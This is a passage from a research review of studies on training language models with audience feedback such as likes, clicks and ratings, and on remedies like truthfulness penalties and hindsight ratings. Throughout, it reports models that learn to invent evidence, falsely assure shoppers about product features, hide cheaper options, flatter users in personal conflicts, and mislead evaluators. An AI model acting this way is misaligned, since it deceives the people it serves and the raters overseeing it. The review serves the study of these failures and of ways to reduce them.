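The definitions are also narrow. A text counts as disinformation if it contains a number not in the source. For example, one post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78. This check would miss an invented quotation and flag a true figure from another source. A text counts as populist if it uses charged phrases such as "take back", which a candidate can use honestly.

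Harm rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons between a trained model and its untrained version. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The gains in win rate were similar or larger, but harm rose in only 13 of the 20 comparisons. Misrepresentation and populism increased again. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

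The experiment would have been more convincing with a third group of models trained on randomly chosen texts, because fine-tuning a model on its own writing may make it less careful regardless of which texts are used. In Qwen's sales pitches, misrepresentation rose while the win rate hardly changed, which is slight evidence of this effect, although the numbers are small.

### What real customers chose

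El and Zou tested one of the models on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products and asked which pitch would make them more likely to buy. In each pair, one pitch was by the original Llama and the other by the version trained with text feedback. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost exactly its win rate with simulated customers.

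This suggests that training on a simulated audience can produce text that real people prefer. The evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.00016 implies, because the calculation treats all 925 choices as independent even though about 19 people judged each pair. If choices about the same pair had a correlation of 0.2, the result would not be significant at the 5% level. The test also does not show whether people preferred the misleading pitches.

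*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on real customers' clicks on advertisements. Advertisers on Facebook often run several texts with the same image and target audience. For each pair of texts, the researchers marked the one that a larger share of viewers clicked on as chosen and the other as rejected. Thousands of people may have seen each text, so each pair provides far more evidence than a single vote, although Facebook's delivery system may have shown the texts to somewhat different people.

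They trained a reward model on the pairs and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, with a penalty for length. They also tried a reward model that learned to predict each text's click rate separately, but it was worse at ranking similar texts, presumably because only pairs cancel out the effects of the product and the image.

In a ten-week A/B test with 34,849 advertisers, those who had the new model got 6.7% more clicks per view than those who had a model trained to imitate good advertisements (about 3.3% versus 3.1%). The true increase could plausibly be from about 1% to 13%.

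Jiang and colleagues describe clicks as a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. The main paper reports no measure of accuracy, so the test cannot show whether the advertisements became more misleading. Advertisers had to approve each text before it ran and might have caught false claims about their products, but they also profit from clicks.

### Attitude change in real people

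*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured both persuasion and accuracy with real participants. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100. Most then discussed it with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, for nine minutes on average. Afterwards, participants rated their agreement again. A chatbot's effect was the difference between its participants' final ratings and those of a control group who had no such conversation.

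The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that predicted from a partial conversation how persuasive the whole would be. In later experiments, it picked the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, as Chai's reward model had done with four. This also deals with the problem of giving credit to single replies, because the reward model estimates how each reply changes the likely persuasiveness of the whole conversation.

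They also tried fine-tuning models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, a method similar to El and Zou's rejection fine-tuning. A search-enabled version of GPT-4o checked the chatbots' factual claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Both columns in the table are in percentage points.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
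|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses the replies (two Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations (same models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of the smaller Llama model, which has 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August version of GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points to the effect of commercial models such as GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the gain was smaller because these models write more uniform replies, which leaves less to choose from.

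Imitation made the models more accurate but not more persuasive, possibly because GPT-4o had written many of the conversations they imitated. El and Zou's models imitated their own earlier texts, not those of a better writer.

The largest loss of accuracy came from OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o. The March version was the one that OpenAI went back to after withdrawing the April update, and Sam Altman had called it too sycophantic. This experiment cannot show whether training on users' choices caused the loss, and OpenAI has not said what changed between the two versions.

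A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the original persuasive effect. But attitude change is a strange outcome to train on, because it measures only how far someone moved towards a position the researchers had assigned, not whether they ended up better informed. The positions came from both left and right, so a chatbot got equal credit for moving one person towards a policy and another away from it.

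### Are false claims a cause of persuasion or a by-product?

The chatbots in this study persuaded mainly by supplying facts, or what looked like facts. Of the eight strategies tested, instructing the chatbot to provide information worked best. It added 2.3 points to the effect of a plain instruction to be persuasive, about as much as the reward model added for Llama. Telling the chatbot about the person it was talking to added only 0.4 points.

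When instructed to provide information, the March version of GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive conditions overall, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the false claims were a by-product. When they told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information instruction. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points, so this was a weak test of whether lying helps. They also found that conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once they accounted for the total number of claims.

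*Just the Facts* (2026) supports the view that persuasion depends on information. It examined conversations in which an AI talks people out of conspiracy theories, and changed one feature at a time. Shorter replies, a debate format and openness about the AI's aim made little difference. The AI became substantially less persuasive only when it had to argue without factual evidence.

Inventing claims can still increase a model's reward when real evidence is scarce. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* tested this with historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and a larger one played the juror. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so invented claims were easy to identify. The reward depended only on how much the prosecutor raised the juror's estimated probability of convicting, apart from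 a small bonus for correct formatting.

When the juror began at 10%, reinforcement learning raised the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor's average increase from 49 points to 86. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Nearly every trial had at least one, compared with 73% when the juror began at 50%.

Logical argument was also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, so honest methods could earn reward too. But misrepresenting evidence, making it up and pressing the juror to change their mind were among the strategies most strongly associated with these shifts. Fabrication seemed to help here but not in the British experiments, perhaps because a prosecutor with ten pieces of evidence soon runs out of real facts, while a chatbot arguing about immigration can always find another. A language model playing a juror may also be easier to fool than a person.

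Training a model to win an audience does not necessarily make it deceptive. Llama's posts won more likes while containing less disinformation, and Hackenburg's imitation training improved accuracy. But if the reward depends only on the audience's response, an invented fact is rewarded as much as a real one, as long as the audience can't tell the difference.

### Adding truth to the instructions or the reward

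The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be truthful. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had GPT-4o argue for or against it. About nine in ten of these theories were false. Without a requirement to be truthful, GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against it. In a separate experiment, the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, and it raised belief by 4.6 points and lowered it by 11.0.

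The requirement therefore removed most of the model's ability to mislead people while leaving its ability to correct them largely intact. This is partly because in 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote the theory, it did not really try, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Developers can also build such limits into a model. Even when allowed to invent evidence, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in them by 16 to 23 points.

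However, these experiments did not train GPT-4o to be more persuasive. El and Zou's models were also instructed to stay faithful to the source, but in most cases training made them less faithful. The same thing happened in the Old Bailey study when the prosecutor was given definitions of acceptable and unacceptable strategies. Unacceptable strategies became less common at first, but returned as training continued.

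Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each type of unacceptable strategy that a judge model found in a trial. This penalty cut the number of types per trial by more than half. The prosecutor still became about a quarter more persuasive, a much smaller gain than without the penalty. The best results came from first fine-tuning the prosecutor on honest arguments written by GPT-5.4-mini and then applying the penalty. Even so, false and distorted claims were harder to remove than threats and pressure. The same Qwen model served as juror and as judge in both training and the final test, so the prosecutor may partly have learned to avoid what that model flags.

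After being trained to recognise invented claims, the prosecutor could identify them almost perfectly, but it used unacceptable strategies about as often as before. The training taught it to answer a question about its claims but did not change the reward for making them.

Some loss of persuasive power is desirable, because a weak case should persuade fewer people. The loss hurts a company only if its product or argument depends on people believing something false, and such a company has little reason to add the penalty.

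A penalty on false statements also cannot stop a model from misleading people with true ones. In Costello's experiments, GPT-4o could still raise belief in conspiracy theories by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by scoring what the listener ends up believing. A chatbot tried to persuade a simulated buyer to view a house with five known features. A language model estimated the buyer's beliefs about those features before and after the conversation, and the chatbot lost reward if the beliefs had moved away from the truth. This measure matched human judgements of deception better than counting false statements did.

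On this measure, where lower is better, a standard Llama chat model scored 0.49 and a model trained to avoid misleading the buyer scored 0.11. The second model also scored lower for getting the buyer to a viewing, at 0.40 against 0.53. The honesty training may not explain this, because a model trained only to succeed also scored 0.40. When the researchers used KTO to reward both success and honesty, the model scored 0.41 for success and 0.29 for deception, compared with 0.40 and 0.44 when they rewarded success alone. Adding the honesty reward did not reduce success in that comparison, but success was already low because training for it had not worked.

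The method needs a list of true facts to compare the buyer's beliefs with. A seller can provide one for a house or a phone case, but for most of the 707 political issues in Hackenburg's experiments, people disagree about which facts belong on the list.

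## Ratings given after the consequences are known

A misled buyer often discovers the truth after paying, so a developer could penalise deception by asking for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). A language model simulates the consequences of a conversation, and the rater sees them before judging the chatbot.

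### A television with the wrong resolution

In the main experiment, a chatbot advises a customer who is choosing between three products. The chatbot has a table of each product's price and eight features, but the customer has to ask about the features. One customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants to pay as little as possible. Options A and C both have 8K resolution, and they cost $1,860 and $1,438. Option B costs only $1,010, but the table doesn't give its resolution.

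A model trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. A model trained on hindsight ratings recommended C. When the conversation ended, the customer who chose B had apparently saved $428 and had good reason to give a high rating, because the disappointment came only later.

Liang and colleagues therefore measured the customer's benefit separately from the rating. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one whose purchase lacks the required feature scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If only A and C are suitable, buying C scores 1 and buying A scores 0.77.

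### Foresight and hindsight

An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, and the chatbot can change those expectations. Liang and colleagues define the foresight value as the benefit the customer expects. The hindsight value is the benefit predicted by a simulator that estimates what the product is like without using the conversation. A false claim can still persuade the customer to buy the wrong product, but it can't raise the simulator's estimate of that product.

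Suppose, with invented numbers, that the customer values a cheap 8K television at 1, an expensive 8K television at 0.7, and a television without 8K resolution at −1. There is a 20% chance that B has 8K resolution, but the chatbot's assurance makes the customer 95% sure that it does.

- The foresight value of buying B is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9.
- The hindsight value of buying B is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6.
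- Honest advice to buy C is worth 0.7 by either measure.

A customer who rates the two replies immediately prefers the false assurance, and one who rates them afterwards prefers the honest advice.

Liang and colleagues also prove that the rating gets closer to the full benefit as the rater sees more of what happens. If the rater sees N steps, the steps that remain unseen can change the difference in benefit between two replies by at most

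γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

R is the gap between the best and worst possible reward in one step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later steps count. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 9 when N = 0, about 3.1 after 10 steps and about 0.05 after 50. The proof assumes raters correctly value what they see, apart from random errors, so it covers consequences that have not yet appeared but not those the rater misunderstands.

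### Simulated shopping trips

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters played the customer and also simulated the outcomes. Each preference pair took four steps:

1. The customer consults the chatbots of two online stores about the same kind of product.
2. In each store, the customer buys one of three products or nothing.
3. The customer learns whether each purchase has the required feature.
4. The customer says which store gave the better service, and that store's conversation becomes the chosen one.

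For comparison, the researchers collected immediate ratings by leaving out the third step. They gathered 10,000 training pairs for each task, which they used directly in DPO and to train a reward model for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method.

The table shows the results for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Ratings and benefit both run from −1 to 1.

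| Training | Rating, immediate feedback | Benefit, immediate feedback | Rating, hindsight | Benefit, hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, customers were very satisfied, although on average they would have done better to buy nothing. The lowest possible score for a purchase is −1, so the PPO model's average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of its customers bought something unsuitable. PPO harmed customers significantly more than DPO did, perhaps because a PPO model keeps writing new replies during training and can find more persuasive falsehoods.

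Hindsight made the average benefit positive, but it was only 0.18 out of a maximum of 1. Ratings also fell from about 4.9 to between 3.7 and 3.8 on the original five-point scale, so a company that looked only at satisfaction would choose the model that misled its customers.

Liang and colleagues repeated the experiment with chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses, using a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The hidden features included whether an Italian restaurant made fresh pasta and whether a data science course offered a certificate. As before, training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction but lowered the actual benefit, while training on hindsight feedback raised the benefit substantially.

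Training only on shopping also affected honesty in other areas. On the hallucination tests in TrustLLM, a benchmark of trustworthiness, the Llama 3 model's average accuracy was 44% before this training, 43% after training with immediate feedback and 50% after training with hindsight.

### Two hundred human shoppers

The researchers then tested two of the DPO models on 200 people. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Those who had bought a product then learned whether it met the requirement and were allowed to return it. Afterward, all participants rated the chatbot again.

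| | Model trained on immediate ratings | Model trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The two models looked equally good in ratings given before the outcome was known. Those ratings were correlated with the benefit to users for the model trained with hindsight, but not significantly for the model that misled people. An A/B test using only those ratings would have missed the problem with the misleading model, much as OpenAI's test of the April 2025 GPT-4o update missed its sycophancy.

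This is good evidence that training on simulated hindsight can help real people, but the purchases were imaginary. Participants never used the products they chose, and they learned the outcome within minutes from a message on the screen. The test also used only ten shopping scenarios.

### Advice about personal conflicts

People also ask chatbots for advice that is harder to judge than shopping advice, because nobody can look up the right answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about conflicts with other people. They first compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than the advisers did. When readers of a Reddit forum had agreed that the writer of a post was in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time.

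They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. One also varied how warm the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a critical chatbot for eight rounds.

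The table shows the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply, compared with a critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined conflict, varied tone | Imagined conflict, varied source | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

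Participants preferred the replies that made them less willing to apologise or make amends. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those in the sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% in the other condition. Participants rated a reply lower if they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them no less.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as support. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic, rather than flattery making them less so. In the live chats, nobody had judged who was at fault, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint with the same title that they deliberately asked about ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts.

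The study also measured intentions and ended before anyone could act on them. It shows that approval and willingness to make amends move in opposite directions, but not that participants would later regret following the advice.

Some people want affirmation and find it useful. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed six months of discussion on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users found the flattery irritating or worrying, but others dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation sought it out for emotional support. Penalising all affirmation would ignore this benefit, but users could report it in a later rating.

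People can also like advice that has no effect on what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to divide a possible lottery win of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. They preferred an AI's advice to a person's, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. The AI was told to advise, not to persuade, but the result is still a reason for caution about the finding that simulated donors gave more than twice as much after DPO.

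### Models that became more convincing but not more accurate

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) seemed to show that ordinary training on human preferences teaches models to fool their raters. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long stories and to solve programming problems. Paid evaluators then had three minutes to check each answer or ten minutes to check each program.

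| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model trained on ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

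Correctness barely changed. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests but failed harder ones. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, accuracy improved and the models misled evaluators far less.

Later work has undermined much of this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to about 480. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. The model in training could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model had no way to check its answers, so training could reward almost nothing except plausibility.

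Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on Arena votes with a newer Llama model. They gave the full story to both models and had the model in training reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, whereas in the original run it had fallen. When they brought back the shortened stories but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing and no longer fell as the reward rose. The shortened stories therefore explain why the model learned so little, but they don't alone explain why its accuracy originally fell.

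Wen's team replied that shortened texts and limited information are part of realistic human evaluation, and that judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either. This is a reasonable defence of limiting what the rater sees, since real raters often can't check everything, but it doesn't justify having the model answer questions about a story it hasn't read. Chandna and colleagues add that the earlier judges had other help in checking the answers.

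The critique is inconclusive because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or rerun the other two versions. The programming version had a milder form of the same flaw, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short. The critics accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and Carroll also co-wrote the study in which chatbots learned to manipulate simulated users. But the 2024 experiment is no longer good evidence of how strong the incentive to mislead is in normal training.

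### What the customer never finds out

Even with hindsight, raters can judge only by what they can observe. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The model trained with hindsight described A as the only suitable choice. The customer bought it and found that the racks were adjustable, so nothing seemed wrong.

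The customer had overpaid by $180 but couldn't have known to complain without knowing about B. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to hide or misstate prices. In another version of the experiment, they showed the simulated customer the full details of all three products, which aligned the ratings with the customer's benefit. Real customers rarely get such a complete comparison.

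The simulated consequences can also be wrong. In the television example, the simulator would label the pair correctly as long as it estimated the chance that B has 8K resolution at below 85%, because the value of B would then stay below the 0.7 for honest advice. Nothing the chatbot says can raise that estimate. But if the simulator's estimates for products like B are already too high, training will reward the false assurance every time.

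Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator, the 7-billion-parameter model they were training. After PPO, the average benefit was 0.12, compared with 0.18 when the larger model simulated the outcomes. This is encouraging, but checking whether a television has a certain feature is much easier than predicting whether a friendship will survive without an apology.

The simulated customers resembled real ones on this task. In a separate check, 30 people judged the pairs of stores in ten scenarios, and the majority's judgment matched the language model's every time. The model's purchases and other actions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios are too few for much confidence, since a model that matched the majority only 75% of the time would still match it in all ten about once in 18 attempts. Liang and colleagues add that the same outcome can matter more to one person than to another,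 and that complicated situations will need simulations that adapt to the user and the context.

### Regret and continued belief

People may misjudge a chatbot even after experiencing the consequences. *Who's in Charge?* examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were much lower when users showed signs of having acted against their own values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, and then wrote things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition."

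These low ratings suggest that hindsight can work outside a simulation, but the evidence is partly circular because the researchers often recognised such cases by the user's expression of regret, and people who express regret are likely to give a thumbs-down.

Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Some had ended relationships or lost money because of conspiracy theories that the chatbot had endorsed, yet most still believed the theories and did not regret what they had done. Such users might give the same thumbs-up if asked again after a month. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice not to apologise to a friend may blame the friend when the friendship ends.

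A rater outside the conversation may be less likely to share the user's false belief, and a simulator could show them what happened next. But they would know less about the user's circumstances, and the simulator would have to identify the belief as false.

### Harms that appear after months

Many effects of talking to a chatbot develop too slowly for a same-day rating to capture. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared AI that sought a relationship with the user with AI that avoided one. The relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood by 2.5 percentage points more in the moment, but the benefit shrank over repeated sessions and the AI produced no lasting gain in wellbeing. Participants who had emotional conversations with the AI had relatively worse emotional wellbeing, which the paper suggests may reflect a missed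 opportunity rather than direct harm.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year. Those who kept using chatbots for companionship tended to have lower wellbeing later, which the paper links to less contact with other people. Only 439 of the 1,182 original participants completed the second survey, though the researchers corrected for this statistically. They did not choose at random who used chatbots for companionship, so other changes in people's lives may explain part of the result.

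Simulating a year is much harder than simulating a purchase. After 50 steps, the limit in Liang's formula is about 0.05 if γ is 0.9, but still about 60 if γ is 0.99, which gives distant effects more weight. Errors can also build up more in longer simulations. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes asking real users to reflect on past conversations at several later points and combining their answers with records of what they did. This would replace simulated consequences with real ones, but many people would drop out or forget the conversation, and much else would have happened to them by then.

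Even a rating given after the consequences are known usually comes only from the user. If a flattering answer convinces someone not to apologise, it also harms the person owed the apology, who never rates the chatbot. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that developers who train for long-term benefit must state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period, by which values and how the benefits and harms should be distributed.
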